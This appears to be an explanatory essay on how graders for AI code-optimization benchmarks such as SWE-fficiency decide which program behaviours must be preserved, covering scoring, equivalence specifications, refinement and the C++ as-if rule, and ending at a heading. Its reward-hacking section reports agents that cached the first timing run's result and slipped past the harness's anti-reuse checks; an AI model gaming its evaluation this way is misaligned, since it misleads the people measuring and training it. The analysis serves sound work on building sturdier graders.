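# Choosing which observable behaviours a code-improvement grader should treat as binding

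## Code-improvement graders and the behaviours they compare

A code-improvement grader is a program that scores the changes an AI agent makes to existing software. It runs the original and the agent's version, measures whether the new version is better, and checks that it still behaves like the original. In most current graders, "better" means faster. Researchers use such graders to compare language models and, more recently, to produce training data for them.

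Someone has to choose, on purpose or by default, which of a program's behaviours the grader compares. Besides returning values, a program raises exceptions, writes log lines, prints warnings, allocates memory and calls other systems in some order. An *observable* is any behaviour of a running program that the grader can record. A *binding observable* is one whose change makes the grader reject the rewrite or lower its reward. The binding observables form the grader's *observation set*, and each has a *comparator*, the rule that decides whether two recorded values count as the same.

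The agent starts with a repository (a project's full source code at a fixed point in its history) and a slow workload, usually a short script that calls that code. It can read files, run commands and edit anything, and it returns a patch, a list of line-by-line edits. The grader applies the patch, runs the correctness checks and times the workload. GSO is a benchmark of 102 such tasks (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025). To pass, a patch must apply cleanly, satisfy assertions about the program's outputs, and reach at least 95% of the speed of the *expert patch*, the human-written change that a benchmark uses as its reference solution.

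In bug-fixing benchmarks, by contrast, a test fails at the start and the agent has to make it pass, so the test defines the task. Ma and Reddi (2026), in a blog post titled *SWE-fficiency*, call performance work "pass-to-pass" because the code is already correct and the tests, which pass before the agent changes anything, must still pass afterwards. These tests define only what the agent must not break, and the score doesn't penalise changes to any behaviour they leave out.

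### SWE-fficiency as an example of current practice

The paper *SWE-FFICIENCY* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) gives a full description of SWE-fficiency, the benchmark behind that blog post. Its 498 tasks come from nine Python libraries, including numpy, pandas and scikit-learn. Each task began as a pull request, a change that a developer proposed on GitHub, and each change made something measurably faster.

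The benchmark needs changes that add no behaviour, so Ma and colleagues filtered for them. They kept a pull request only if its description contained a word such as "perf" or "speedup", it changed the code's syntax and not just comments, and it modified no tests. The last condition is the most important. Developers who add a feature normally add a test for it, so a change that modifies no tests probably adds no feature.

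That filter is sensible but limited. A pull request that modifies no tests probably changed nothing that the tests check, but it may still have dropped a log line or swapped the order of two calls. If no test checked either, the developer had no test to update. The expert patches may therefore have changed untested behaviour, and a grader with a larger observation set could reject some of them.

The gate consists of each repository's existing unit tests. For every task, Ma and colleagues ran the test suite under a coverage tool, which records the lines each test executes, and selected the tests that run code the expert patch modified. Each task must have at least one such test, and the average is about 54,000 per task.

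This may well protect return values, but coverage records which lines ran, not what the test compared afterwards. A test can execute the line that prints a warning and then assert only that the returned table has the right number of columns. SWE-fficiency has no written list of binding observables, so the observation set is whatever the contributors to nine libraries happened to assert over the years.

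Unit tests are also poor at revealing slow code, because developers keep them quick to run. Ma and colleagues therefore wrote a separate workload script for each task by hand, which Ma and Reddi say took nearly 200 hours. Ma and colleagues kept only tasks where the expert's gain exceeded twice the standard deviation of the timing measurement.

The score for one task is the *speedup ratio*:

$$SR = \frac{\text{Speedup}_{\text{agent}}}{\text{Speedup}_{\text{expert}}}, \qquad \text{Speedup} = \frac{T_{\text{before}}}{T_{\text{after}}}$$

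Suppose the expert made the workload 5 times faster and the agent made it 1.2 times faster. Then SR = 1.2/5 = 0.24. If the agent's patch fails the tests, the grader treats it as an empty patch with a speedup of 1, so SR = 1/5 = 0.2. The only penalty for breaking the software is losing credit for the speedup, which lowers the agent's score here by 0.04.

To combine the tasks, SWE-fficiency takes a harmonic mean, with a floor of 0.001 under each ratio:

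$$HM = \frac{N}{\sum_i 1/\max(SR_i,\ 0.001)}$$

Low values pull a harmonic mean down sharply. Suppose an agent matches the expert on 497 tasks but has its patch rejected on one where the expert achieved a speedup of 1,000 or more. (The largest expert speedup in the set is about 249,000.) The rejected task adds 1,000 to the denominator and the others add 497 in total. That one rejection, whether or not the agent deserved it, lowers the score from 1 to 498/1,497, or about 0.33.

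Ma and colleagues tested 15 models. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first at 0.225, followed by GPT-5 at 0.157 and GPT-5.2 at 0.148. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, audited the public leaderboard results as of 30 April 2026. Opus 4.5 was still first, and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 had entered in third place at 0.155.

LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed a higher score of 0.348 for the model MiniMax M3 in June 2026 and marked it as self-reported and unverified. This score is not comparable with the others because MiniMax, the model's developer, ran the test on its own infrastructure with a different agent framework, a smaller machine and a time limit of two hours instead of the official three.

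Ma and colleagues report that agents achieve on average less than 0.23 times the expert speedup. That average is a harmonic mean, and it is misleading as a summary of typical performance. Chen and colleagues found that the median per-task ratio was 0.986 for Opus 4.5 and 1.006 for Opus 4.6, so these models roughly match the expert on a typical task. The ten worst tasks account for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in each model's score, and a single task accounts for a third of the weight in Opus 4.5's. When Chen and colleagues raised the floor to 0.5 so that no one task could dominate, Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.225 to 0.904 and Opus 4.6 overtook it.

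They also replayed the expert patches on four types of cloud machine, and only 411 of the 498 met the benchmark's validity rule every time. The low official scores are therefore weak evidence that agents write slow code, and better evidence that a few failures lower the score sharply.

Some of those failures are broken tests. In Ma and colleagues' results, 9% of Opus 4.5's patches made the tests fail, compared with 18% for GPT-5 and 45% for GPT-5 mini. These figures include only breakages that the existing tests could detect.

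*FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compares return values, exceptions, standard output and error streams, and exit codes, and any mismatch fails the gate. Of 1,080 attempts by six recent models, 774 passed. GPT-6 Astra passed in 79.4% of its attempts, Claude Opus 5 in 78.9% and Claude Fable 5 in 64.4%. Comparing these rates with SWE-fficiency's would not isolate the effect of checking more behaviours, because half of the 60 FrontierRefactor tasks ask for a rewrite in another programming language, which makes it much easier to break something.

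*SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) measures peak memory alongside running time, but treats memory as something the agent should improve rather than leave unchanged. Graders can therefore use the same observable as part of the reward or as a constraint on it, or ignore it, as SWE-fficiency's scoring does with memory.

Until recently this mostly affected rankings, but it now also affects what models learn. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes a pipeline inspired by SWE-fficiency that turns performance-related pull requests into recorded agent sessions for training. The pipeline uses correctness checks and workloads of the same general kind as SWE-fficiency's. If the checks wrongly pass or fail a patch, the mistake can end up in the training data.

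### False alarms, missed breakage and reward hacking

A code-improvement grader can misjudge behaviour in two ways. A *false alarm* is an acceptable rewrite that the grader rejects, and a *missed breakage* is a harmful rewrite that it accepts. Missed breakages come from *hidden breakage*, a harmful change in behaviour that the grader's existing checks do not detect. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of expert-written engineering tasks, gives the example of an agent that is graded only by tests and can earn full marks for a change that breaks a property the task description required it to keep.

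If the inputs and comparators stay fixed, adding an observable to the set can only turn acceptances into rejections. Some of the new rejections catch real damage and the rest are false alarms. The proportion of false alarms has to be measured, and it differs a good deal between observables such as exceptions and log lines.

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. It overlaps with missed breakage but is not the same, because an agent can break something by mistake and can also cheat while every output stays correct.

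Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PerfAgent*, encountered the second case on a 100-task sample of SWE-fficiency, a benchmark that times each workload by running it many times. Their agent, which received the measured time as feedback, learned to store the result of the first run and return it on all later runs. The average time fell sharply, although the first run, the only one that still did the computation, was no faster. Their detector flagged 18 patches as hacks, 14 of which stored results or kept some other state between runs. When they timed only the first run, the number of flagged patches fell from 18 to 3.

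Ma and colleagues had already added checks against this sort of reuse to SWE-fficiency's harness, the code that runs the evaluation, after seeing agents try to carry computations over between timing runs. Deng and colleagues found that agents got past these checks inside the loop.

The term "false positive" names opposite errors in two literatures. In software testing, "positive" means that the test raised an alarm, so a false positive is a test that fails on good code. In the literature on training rewards, "positive" means that the grader gave the reward, so a false positive is a bad solution that was rewarded. Anyone who reads both can easily quote a rate backwards. Wang and colleagues use the term in a third sense, for unchanged code that the timing check counts as faster, and they call a good patch that fails because of an unreliable test a "false rejection". The terms "false alarm"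 and "missed breakage" avoid this confusion.

### The price file

For example, a shop might have a function that reads a file of product prices in different currencies, with one product per row. If a row is malformed, the function skips it and prints a warning on stderr, the stream programs conventionally use for error messages. It writes a log line for every row. For each valid row, it also calls a currency service over the network to get the exchange rate. It then returns a table with all the prices in one currency. On a file with 10,000 rows, the network calls take up nearly all of the time.

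An agent receives the job of making this faster, and three attempts come back.

Rewrite A fetches each exchange rate once and reuses it for the rest of the file. It also replaces the per-row log lines with one summary line at the end.

Rewrite B returns the same table as the original, but no longer prints the warning about malformed rows.

Rewrite C stores the finished table under the file's name. When the program requests the same file again, it immediately gets the stored table, which is out of date if the file has changed in the meantime.

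Say the file has 12 malformed rows and uses three currencies. A grader that could record everything would see this:

| | Original | Rewrite A | Rewrite B | Rewrite C, first call | Rewrite C, later calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned table | built from the current file | same, unless a rate moves during the run | same | same | the table from the first call |
| Warnings on stderr | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
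| Log lines | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Calls to the currency service | 9,988 | 3 | 9,988 | 9,988 | 0 |

A test that reads one file once and compares only the returned table will accept all three, as long as the exchange rates don't change. If the grader then times the function in a loop over the same file, Rewrite C will be by far the fastest.

Even a grader that compares every row of observables above will miss differences that its inputs don't trigger. On a single call, it rejects Rewrite A for its logs and its missing network calls, rejects Rewrite B for its missing warnings, and accepts Rewrite C, which does exactly what the original does on a first call. The grader has to call the function a second time to detect anything wrong with C, and it has to change the file between the two calls to detect the stale table.

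Deciding which of the three rewrites the grader should accept also requires knowing things that aren't in the code, such as whether a person or another program reads those 12 warnings, whether an auditor needs the log line for each row, and whether the currency service charges per call.

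## Writing a specification of observables

The three rewrites of the price file are hard to judge because nobody has written down what the function's users rely on. Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, give a format for doing so. Their system, FEAgent, uses language models to predict how two versions of a program behave when running them is impossible or unsafe, and it found behavioural differences in more than a quarter of the test-passing patches they examined. A code-improvement grader can run both versions and doesn't need the predictions, but someone still has to decide what it compares. Their specification has four parts:

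$$\Sigma = (D,\ O,\ \Gamma,\ \tau)$$

- $D$ is the set of admissible inputs.
- $O$ is the observation set, including a comparator for each observable.
- $\Gamma$ is a list of assumptions about the environment, such as files, clocks, libraries and network services.
- $\tau$ is the policy for time limits and termination.

An original program $P_s$ and a rewrite $P_t$ are equivalent under $\Sigma$ when

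$$P_s \equiv_\Sigma P_t \iff \forall x \in D:\ O\big([\![P_s]\!]_{\Gamma,\tau}(x)\big) = O\big([\![P_t]\!]_{\Gamma,\tau}(x)\big)$$

The double brackets stand for everything a program does when it runs on input $x$ under the assumptions $\Gamma$ and the limits $\tau$. $O$ keeps only the behaviours that the specification covers. The equals sign means that each of those behaviours matches under its own comparator, and $\forall$ ("for all") requires this for every input in $D$.

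An input here means one use of the program, including its arguments and any relevant state at the start, such as the contents of the price file on disk. Behaviour on inputs outside $D$ doesn't count against a rewrite, so the boundary of $D$ can decide the verdict. Kachroo and colleagues give an example from EquiBench, a collection of program pairs labelled as equivalent or not. Both programs add up the first $n$ decimal digits of $a/b$. One does long division with whole numbers, and the other converts the quotient to a floating-point number and reads off its digits. For 10/3 and $n = 16$ they print 48 and 50, because the floating-point version rounds its last digit to 5. At 15 digits both print 45. EquiBench had labelled the pair equivalent, and for this fraction the label would be right if $D$ only included $n$ up to 15.

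For the price file, $\Gamma$ might state that exchange rates stay constant during a run. The grader can make this true by replacing the currency service with a stand-in that returns stored answers.

$\tau$ needs care when the goal is speed. By default, FEAgent requires both versions to end in the same way: normally, with an exception, by timeout or by running forever. Under that rule, a rewrite fails if it is fast enough to finish on an input where the original times out. A speed grader should therefore set a time limit that the original always meets, or exclude from $D$ the inputs on which the original times out.

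Kachroo and colleagues also require that the specification stay fixed once the assessment begins. Otherwise a grader's maintainer could remove any observable that showed a mismatch and declare any rewrite equivalent. If an observable has no comparator, FEAgent returns no verdict.

No grader can check every input in a large $D$, so in practice a grader enforces equivalence under $\Sigma$ only on the inputs it runs. Agreement on a thousand inputs doesn't prove equivalence, though a single mismatch disproves it.

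### Comparators

The simplest comparator is exact equality, which suits whole numbers, exit codes and the types of exceptions. Three others are common.

A *tolerance* is the largest difference at which two numbers still count as matching. Floating-point results often need one, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and reordering additions is a standard way to speed up numerical code.

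A grader can sort both collections into a *canonical order* before comparing them. This would suit the price table if its users look up products by code and never depend on row order.

A *projection* keeps one part of a value and ignores the rest. The grader might compare the type of an exception but not its message, or the number of warnings but not their text.

By default, FEAgent compares return values exactly, with a tolerance for floating-point numbers where the specification declares one. It requires exceptions to have the same type and leaves the treatment of their messages to the specification. External effects, including log lines and file, network and database operations, must occur in the same order unless the specification declares that the order doesn't matter. If the program modifies its arguments, they must end up with the same contents, and two names that referred to the same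 object must still do so. Each task's specification can turn off any of these comparisons or replace its comparator.

Exact equality, canonical order and projection all apply a function to both values and test whether the results are identical. A tolerance allows small differences, which can add up when an agent improves a program over several rounds. With a tolerance of 0.01, 1.000 matches 1.008 and 1.008 matches 1.016, but 1.000 doesn't match 1.016. If the grader compares each version only with the one before it, the output can drift a little further from the original in every round. Comparing every version with the original keeps the output within the tolerance.

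### Three observation sets

FEAgent describes each run by a trace with six components:

$$T_P(x) = (r,\ e,\ s,\ m,\ t,\ \pi)$$

The observables of a run are the return value $r$, the exception $e$, the external side effects $s$, changes to the arguments $m$, the way the run ended $t$, and the step-by-step path through the code $\pi$. The path is evidence of how the program reached its result, but FEAgent doesn't compare it, so a rewrite can take a completely different route to the same behaviour.

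ChangeGuard, the tool that Gröninger, Souza and Pradel (2025), in *ChangeGuard*, describe, checks whether a change to a single Python function preserved its behaviour. It takes the old and new versions out of their project and runs them one after the other on the same values. A neural model helps to fill in whatever is missing, including arguments and the results of calls to other functions. The tool repeats this up to 300 times with different values, or until it finds a difference. It makes four comparisons:

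- the return value, and the arguments as the function leaves them
- everything the function prints to standard output and standard error
- the calls to functions outside the extracted code, with their order and arguments
- the type and arguments of any exception that the code raises deliberately.

The last two follow from the way ChangeGuard runs code. An invented value can crash a function in ways that no real value would, so the tool ignores accidental crashes and compares only explicitly raised exceptions and failed assertions. The outside functions never run, so the tool compares the calls to them instead of their effects. Comparing calls causes most of its false alarms. Of 93 changes that Gröninger and colleagues had labelled as behaviour-preserving, ChangeGuard flagged 27, and 21 of those had moved, removed or altered a function call.

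A grader that runs the whole program can record which requests the program sends and which files it changes, and can ignore how the project's own functions call one another. Removing unnecessary internal calls is an ordinary optimization, so a grader that can observe the effects of those calls has little reason to treat the calls themselves as binding.

The choice of comparator also affects which changes a grader detects. In one of ChangeGuard's test cases, developers added a missing formatting prefix to an exception message, and the tool correctly reported a change in behaviour. A grader that compared only exception types would have missed it.

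The strictest of the three sets comes from work on obfuscators, tools that make code hard to read while preserving what it does. *OBsmith* (Jiang, Zhu and Khurshid, 2026) tests JavaScript obfuscators by comparing a program's trace before and after obfuscation. The trace lists printed output, uncaught exceptions with their messages, and the exit code or timeout. It also records each time the program enters or leaves a block of code, a checksum of the variables at selected points, and selected function calls with their arguments. The two traces must be identical after some normalization, for example of line endings.

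| Behaviour | FEAgent's defaults | ChangeGuard | OBsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return values | compared | compared | only through output and variable checksums |
| Changes to arguments | compared | compared | only through output and variable checksums |
| Exceptions | type | type and arguments, deliberate exceptions only | type and message |
| Calls | external effects, in order | all calls outside the function, in order | selected calls, in order |
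| Path through the code | recorded but not compared | not compared | compared |
| Termination | compared | no separate comparison | compared |

This strictness works for obfuscators because OBsmith inserts its logging statements before the obfuscator runs. The obfuscator receives a program that prints a record of its own steps, and it can scramble the code in any way that leaves the printed record unchanged.

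If a code-improvement grader treated the record of each execution step as binding, it would reject most optimizations, because an agent could hardly skip any steps. Suppose a rewrite replaces a loop over 10,000 rows with one library operation. The original runs the loop body 10,000 times and the rewrite never does, so the traces differ even if every output is correct.

A speed grader would also need to change OBsmith's timeout rule. Jiang and colleagues pass a test if both versions exceed 60 seconds and fail it if only one does. Under this rule, the grader would accept a rewrite without comparing results when both versions timed out, and would reject a rewrite that finished in time when the original didn't.

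All three sets are reasonable for their own purposes. *Equivalence Is In The Eye Of The Beholder* (Gurevich and Huggins, 1997) makes the general point with two programs for a ring buffer, a fixed-size queue that reuses its slots. The first program has two processes, one that receives items and one that sends them. The second has a separate process for each slot. Gurevich and Huggins prove that the two programs match step for step. However, the first counts items with integers that grow without limit, so it could eventually run out of memory on a small computer, while the second needs only single bits. On a machine where acquiring a channel adds overhead, the second would have more overhead because all its processes share the same channels.

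They list four possible definitions of equivalence. The weakest requires the same output for the same input, and the strongest requires that no observer can detect any difference. The other two add a condition on running time, which a speed grader has to leave out because the agent is supposed to change running time. They conclude that no single definition is best for all purposes. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) still lists the criteria for behavioural equivalence among the open challenges.

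### Why a finer set cannot remove false alarms

Adding an observable or making a comparator stricter makes an observation set finer. The effect on the grader's errors follows from the definition of equivalence.

We call $O'$ finer than $O$ if we can compute $O$ from $O'$, meaning that $O = g \circ O'$ for some function $g$. For example, if $O'$ records the text of every warning and $O$ records only the number of warnings, then $g$ counts them.

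Suppose the grader accepts a rewrite under $O'$. Writing $P(x)$ for the behaviour of program $P$ on $x$, this means that for every $x$ in $D$,

$$O'(P_s(x)) = O'(P_t(x))$$

Applying $g$ to both sides gives

$$g(O'(P_s(x))) = g(O'(P_t(x))), \quad\text{that is,}\quad O(P_s(x)) = O(P_t(x))$$

So the grader also accepts the rewrite under $O$. If $A(O)$ is the set of all rewrites that the grader accepts under $O$, then

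$$A(O') \subseteq A(O)$$

Whether a rewrite is harmful depends on the people and programs that use the software, not on what the grader compares. Let $H$ be the set of harmful rewrites. The missed breakages under $O$ are the rewrites in both $A(O)$ and $H$, and the false alarms are the rewrites in neither. Moving from $O$ to $O'$ can remove rewrites from $A$ but can't add any, so it never adds a missed breakage or removes a false alarm.

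Tolerances need a separate argument because they don't test whether two computed values are identical, but the conclusion is the same. Any two numbers within 0.001 of each other are also within 0.01, so tightening a tolerance can only remove acceptances.

The result holds only for a fixed collection of rewrites, whereas an agent in training may write different code once the checks change. It doesn't show how many errors of either kind will change, or how serious they are. It also applies only when one set of observables is finer than the other. For example, a set with return values and warnings rejects Rewrite B, which drops the warnings, and accepts Rewrite A, which shortens the log, while a set with return values and log lines rejects A and accepts B. Neither set is finer than the other, so the result can't be used to rank them.

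Adding inputs to $D$ has the same one-way effect, because the rewrite then has to match in more cases. With $\Gamma$ and $\tau$ fixed, there are three ways to remove a false alarm: compare less, test fewer inputs, or replace equality in the definition with a weaker relation.

### Refinement for programs that can behave in several ways

The definition so far assumes that a program behaves the same way on every run with the same input. Many programs don't, because they use random numbers, run threads that finish in a different order each time, or depend on a service whose answers change. The tools above largely avoid the problem. Gröninger and colleagues assume deterministic code, while Jiang and colleagues avoid generating nondeterministic programs where possible and report only differences that persist when they rerun the test. A grader that works on existing repositories has less control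 over whether the code is deterministic.

For a nondeterministic program, each input has a set of possible behaviours. Let $B_s(x)$ be this set for the original and $B_t(x)$ the set for the rewrite, after $O$ has removed whatever the specification doesn't cover. The grader could require equality, $B_t(x) = B_s(x)$, or it could require *refinement*:

$$B_t(x) \neq \varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad B_t(x) \subseteq B_s(x)$$

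Under refinement, the new program can do only what the old program could already do. A separate condition excludes a rewrite that has no behaviour at all.

Suppose a version of the price function fetches its three exchange rates in parallel and returns the rows in three groups, in the order the rates arrive, and that all six possible orders are equally likely. An agent rewrites the function so that the groups always come back in alphabetical order. If the grader runs each version once and compares the tables exactly, it will reject the rewrite five times out of six, as often as it would reject an unchanged copy of the original.

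Testing whether the full sets of behaviours are equal always fails, because the rewrite can never produce the other five orders. Refinement accepts the rewrite because the original sometimes returns alphabetical order, so any caller that works with the original must already handle it. Refinement would correctly reject the opposite change, from a fixed order to an arbitrary one, because a caller may depend on the fixed order.

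The same reasoning applies to Rewrite A, which fetches each exchange rate once and reuses it. Suppose $\Gamma$ allows the currency service to return a different rate on every call. The original may then use several rates for the same currency within one file, while Rewrite A always uses one. The original could still have returned any table that Rewrite A returns, because the rates might not have changed between calls. Rewrite A therefore passes a refinement check on the returned table, even though the two programs could return different tables when run at the same time.

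Equality is the better rule when the two versions must be fully interchangeable. *Equivalence Checking of Non-deterministic Operations* (Antoy and Hanus, 2019) uses it to check that new versions of software packages behave like old ones. Antoy and Hanus work with Curry, a programming language in which one expression can have several values, and they require both versions to produce exactly the same values in any surrounding program.

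One of their examples also shows that two functions can match under one set of observations and differ under another. Both functions sort a list by trying permutations until one is in order, and for the list [3, 2, 1], both return only the sorted list. But Curry computes only as much of a result as the program needs. If the program needs only the first element, the second function can return 2 as well as 1, because it never finishes checking whether the rest of the list is in order. The first function returns only 1. Comparing complete results would miss this difference. Under refinement, a developer could replace the second function with the first, because the second can also return 1, but could not replace the first with the second.

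Compiler researchers already use refinement. Alive2, for example, checks optimizations in the LLVM compiler framework by proving that the optimized code refines the original.

A refinement check can also accept changes that it should reject. Gurevich and Huggins mention a single-processor version of their ring buffer that gives the same output but permits fewer orderings of the individual steps, which they count as a disadvantage. A refinement check would accept this version despite the loss of parallelism. The problem is worse for a function that shuffles a list. An agent could replace it with one that returns the list unchanged. The new function never shuffles, but it still refines the original, which can also produce that order. For such functions the grader has to compare how often each result occurs.

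The proof about finer sets still holds under refinement, because applying $g$ to every member of both sets keeps one inside the other. In practice, though, a grader has only a sample of the original's possible behaviours, and a legitimate rewrite may show a behaviour missing from that sample.

### The price file under three observation sets

To keep the example simple, let $\Gamma$ hold the exchange rates constant, and let $D$ at first contain only single calls on a freshly started program. The table gives the verdicts under three observation sets, each adding to the one above it. The last column gives the verdict on Rewrite C, which stores its finished table under the file's name, when $D$ also includes a second call after the file has changed.

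| Observation set | Rewrite A | Rewrite B | Rewrite C, single calls | Rewrite C, with a second call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return values and exceptions | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| The same, plus the kind and number of warnings | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| The same, plus exact log lines and calls to other systems | reject | reject | accept | reject |

No verdict changes from "reject" to "accept" down a column, as the proof requires. Adding warnings to the set makes the grader reject Rewrite B, which is useful if somebody uses the warnings to find malformed rows and a false alarm otherwise.

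Adding exact logs and calls catches Rewrite A, but a grader that requires all 9,988 calls to the currency service rules out the only change that could make the function much faster.

A different comparator could avoid that problem by comparing the set of currencies that the program requests and ignoring how often it requests each one. The original and Rewrite A request the same three currencies, so they would match, while a rewrite that requested the wrong currency would still fail. Rewrite A would also need a looser comparator for its log, where one summary line replaces 10,000 separate ones.

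Rewrite C passes under all three sets because $D$ contains only single calls, and a finer set would not catch it. Once $D$ includes a second call on the same file, C fails under the second and third sets because its warnings are missing. It fails under the narrowest set only if the file changes between the calls.

The stored table exists only in Rewrite C, so the specification can't add that case to $D$ by listing the table as part of the starting state for both programs. The easiest solution is to treat a short sequence as one input: request the file, change it, request it again, and compare both tables.

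*Checking Observational Purity of Procedures* (Arora, Komondoor and Ramalingam, 2019) defines the correctness of such stored results over sequences of calls. A procedure is *observationally pure* if it returns the same value for the same argument across every sequence of calls, whatever other code runs in between. The paper's running example, which computes factorials and remembers its most recent answer, is observationally pure because the factorial of a number never changes. The price table depends on the file's contents as well as its name, so the definition fits only if the contents count as part of the argument. The original then qualifies as long as the exchange rates stay constant, but Rewrite C doesn't qualify.

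Arora and colleagues cover every sequence by imagining a caller that repeatedly invokes the procedure with random arguments, and they use a theorem prover to check that the results stay consistent. A grader could run a short version of that caller and edit the files at random between calls. The grader would catch Rewrite C the first time it edited a file the program had already read and then requested that file again.

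## Language contracts and real dependence as grounds for binding

The verdict on Rewrite B, which drops the warnings about malformed rows, depends on the observation set. A specification records which set the grader uses, but the choice of behaviours in it still needs a reason. One possible reason for including a behaviour is that a contract, such as a language standard or a library's documentation, guarantees it. Another is that people or programs rely on it, whether or not it is guaranteed.

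### The as-if rule

Compilers face much the same problem as code-improvement agents, because they rewrite programs to run faster and must not change what the programs do. The C++ standard defines what must stay the same. *General principles*, a chapter of the standard's working draft, describes an abstract machine, an imaginary computer that carries out the source code step by step. The compiled program only has to reproduce the abstract machine's observable behaviour, not its steps. Programmers call this the *as-if rule*, because the program must behave as if it had run as written.

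*General principles* lists three kinds of observable behaviour:

- reads and writes of *volatile* variables, which programmers use for memory that something outside the program, such as a hardware device, may read or change
- the data in the program's files when it ends
- the timing of prompts, which must reach the user before the program waits for an answer.

The cppreference web page *The as-if rule* also lists floating-point settings such as the rounding mode, if the program enables access to them. Running time, memory use and calls between the program's own functions are not on the list, so a compiler may change them. In the page's example, a program reads a volatile variable, adds one to the value in a function call, adds one again in a second call, and writes the sum of the two results to another volatile variable. The GCC compiler replaces both calls with a calculation of twice the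 input plus three, but keeps the single read and the single write. An input of 7 gives 17 either way.

A compiled C++ program has to match only one of the behaviours the abstract machine could have produced, so C++ requires refinement rather than equality.

If the price function were written in C++, the as-if rule would bind a compiler quite tightly. The compiler would have to keep all log lines and warnings, because C++ treats the error stream as a file and the rule protects data written to files. It would also keep every network call, since it usually can't inspect an external library's code to check whether a call has outside effects. No compiler could therefore make any of the three rewrites on its own. The rule protects every byte of output because a compiler can't determine whether anybody reads the log, though a grader's maintainer often can.

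### Exceptions that permit optimization

The C++ committee lets compilers change observable behaviour in two cases. One is *copy elision*. Copying a C++ object runs a function called a copy constructor, which can do anything, including print a line. According to cppreference, a compiler may remove certain copies of temporary objects, along with the matching clean-up calls, even if the copying or clean-up has observable side effects. Two correct compilers can therefore produce programs that print different numbers of lines from the same source.

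The other exception concerns memory allocation. A C++ `new` expression creates an object, normally obtaining memory for it by calling an allocation function named `operator new`. Programmers can replace this function with their own, for example to count allocations. Under the as-if rule alone, a compiler couldn't skip a call to a replacement that affects the program's output.

In proposal N3664, Crowl (2013) argued that a program needs usable memory but not a particular sequence of allocation calls. Allocation had begun to slow programs significantly, and a strict reading of the standard required one call for every `new` expression, which ruled out optimizations that some compilers already performed. The proposal, which became part of C++14, lets a compiler omit a call or merge two allocations into one.

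The permission covers only the global allocation functions, because programmers often tune an allocator written for one class to objects of a specific size. A compiler may merge two allocations only if one object's lifetime strictly contains the other's, and the merged request can't exceed the two original requests plus padding for alignment. This keeps peak memory from rising. When the committee approved the change in April 2013, Clang developer Smith (2013) marked the compiler as not yet compliant because it also applied the permission to calls to `operator new` that didn't come from `new` expressions.

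Five years later, *Compiler optimizing out calls to new()* (Srivastava, 2018), a message to an LLVM mailing list, described a program with its own `operator new`, which set a flag to 1 whenever it ran. The program created an integer, printed the integer and the flag, and deleted the integer. After a change to Clang earlier that year, the flag printed as 0 because the compiler had removed the allocation and never called the program's `operator new`. Srivastava asked whether this was valid. Hal Finkel, a compiler researcher, replied with the clause from the standard, and Srivastava agreed that it settled the question.

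A grader that compared standard output would have correctly reported this change as a difference, since a 1 had become a 0. Under the contract, the difference didn't count. The contract gives compilers a permission that they don't have to use, though. Another user, sneves (2014), had filed a bug report, *clang does not omit unnecessary memory allocations with -std=c++1{y,z}*, because Clang still made an allocation that N3664 allows it to skip.

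### The exemption for undefined behaviour

The C++ standard also places no requirements on any execution that contains an operation with *undefined behaviour*, such as adding 1 to the largest value of a signed integer. A programmer might test for this overflow by checking whether `n + 1 < n`, and stop the program if so. Some compilers delete the test, because they are allowed to assume that the overflow never happens, and without overflow the condition is always false.

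An earlier draft of *General principles* applies the exemption to the entire execution. If an input leads to an undefined operation, no requirements apply to the execution with that input, even to steps before that operation. C++26 narrows the exemption with *observable checkpoints*. An operation is still protected if a checkpoint comes after it and before any undefined operation.

In terms of the specification $\Sigma$, the older rule removes inputs from $D$, the set of admissible inputs. A code-improvement grader could adopt a similar exemption, with care. If the price function's documentation specifies a well-formed file, malformed rows would fall outside $D$, and Rewrite B could drop the warnings without penalty. But somebody wrote code to skip malformed rows and report them, which suggests that such rows do arrive.

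### Where contracts are silent

Most application code has no specification comparable to the C++ standard. A programming language's definition specifies what a print statement does, but not whether a shop's program may stop printing a warning. Any promise to keep the warning would have to come from the shop's own documentation.

Even developers who publish libraries for strangers to use leave a lot undocumented. Mostafa, Rodriguez and Wang (2017), in *A Study on Behavioral Backward Incompatibilities of Java Software Libraries*, ran regression tests across 68 pairs of consecutive versions of 15 popular libraries. In 52 of the pairs, they found a total of 296 behavioural incompatibilities, which are changes in what the code does that can break existing users' code. Neither the API documents nor the release notes described most of them well. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke Me?*,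 cite that study as finding that 27.7% were documented.

This evidence is indirect, because the figure concerns the documentation of changes, and a library may have documented the old behaviour better. Still, a grader that treated only behaviour guaranteed in the documentation as binding would probably miss many changes that users notice, and internal code is unlikely to be better documented than a popular library.

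### Hyrum's law

Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google, reached a much broader principle after years of changing shared libraries there and seeing even simple changes cause failures in distant systems. *Hyrum's law* concerns APIs, the functions and services that one piece of software offers to others. Wright wrote that with enough users, "it does not matter what you promise in the contract". Feathers quotes the rest of the law in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*: "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody."

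Wright starts from the usual division between an interface, which users see, and an implementation, which developers should be free to change. As more people use a system, some of them start to rely on details of the implementation, on purpose or by accident. These details form an unwritten *implicit interface*. It grows gradually, and different users depend on different parts of it. With enough users, it covers the entire implementation, and any change breaks something for someone.

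In one of his examples, an interface promises nothing about performance, but users come to rely on a certain level of it. If every observable behaviour that somebody depends on were binding, running time would be binding too, and a speed grader would have to reject every successful optimization.

Hyrum's law depends on the number of users. It fits numpy or pandas well, but the shop's price function may have four callers, all in one repository, and the shop can read them. Wright was also describing what happens to widely used systems, and it doesn't follow that their developers must preserve every observable behaviour.

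### Counts from library upgrades

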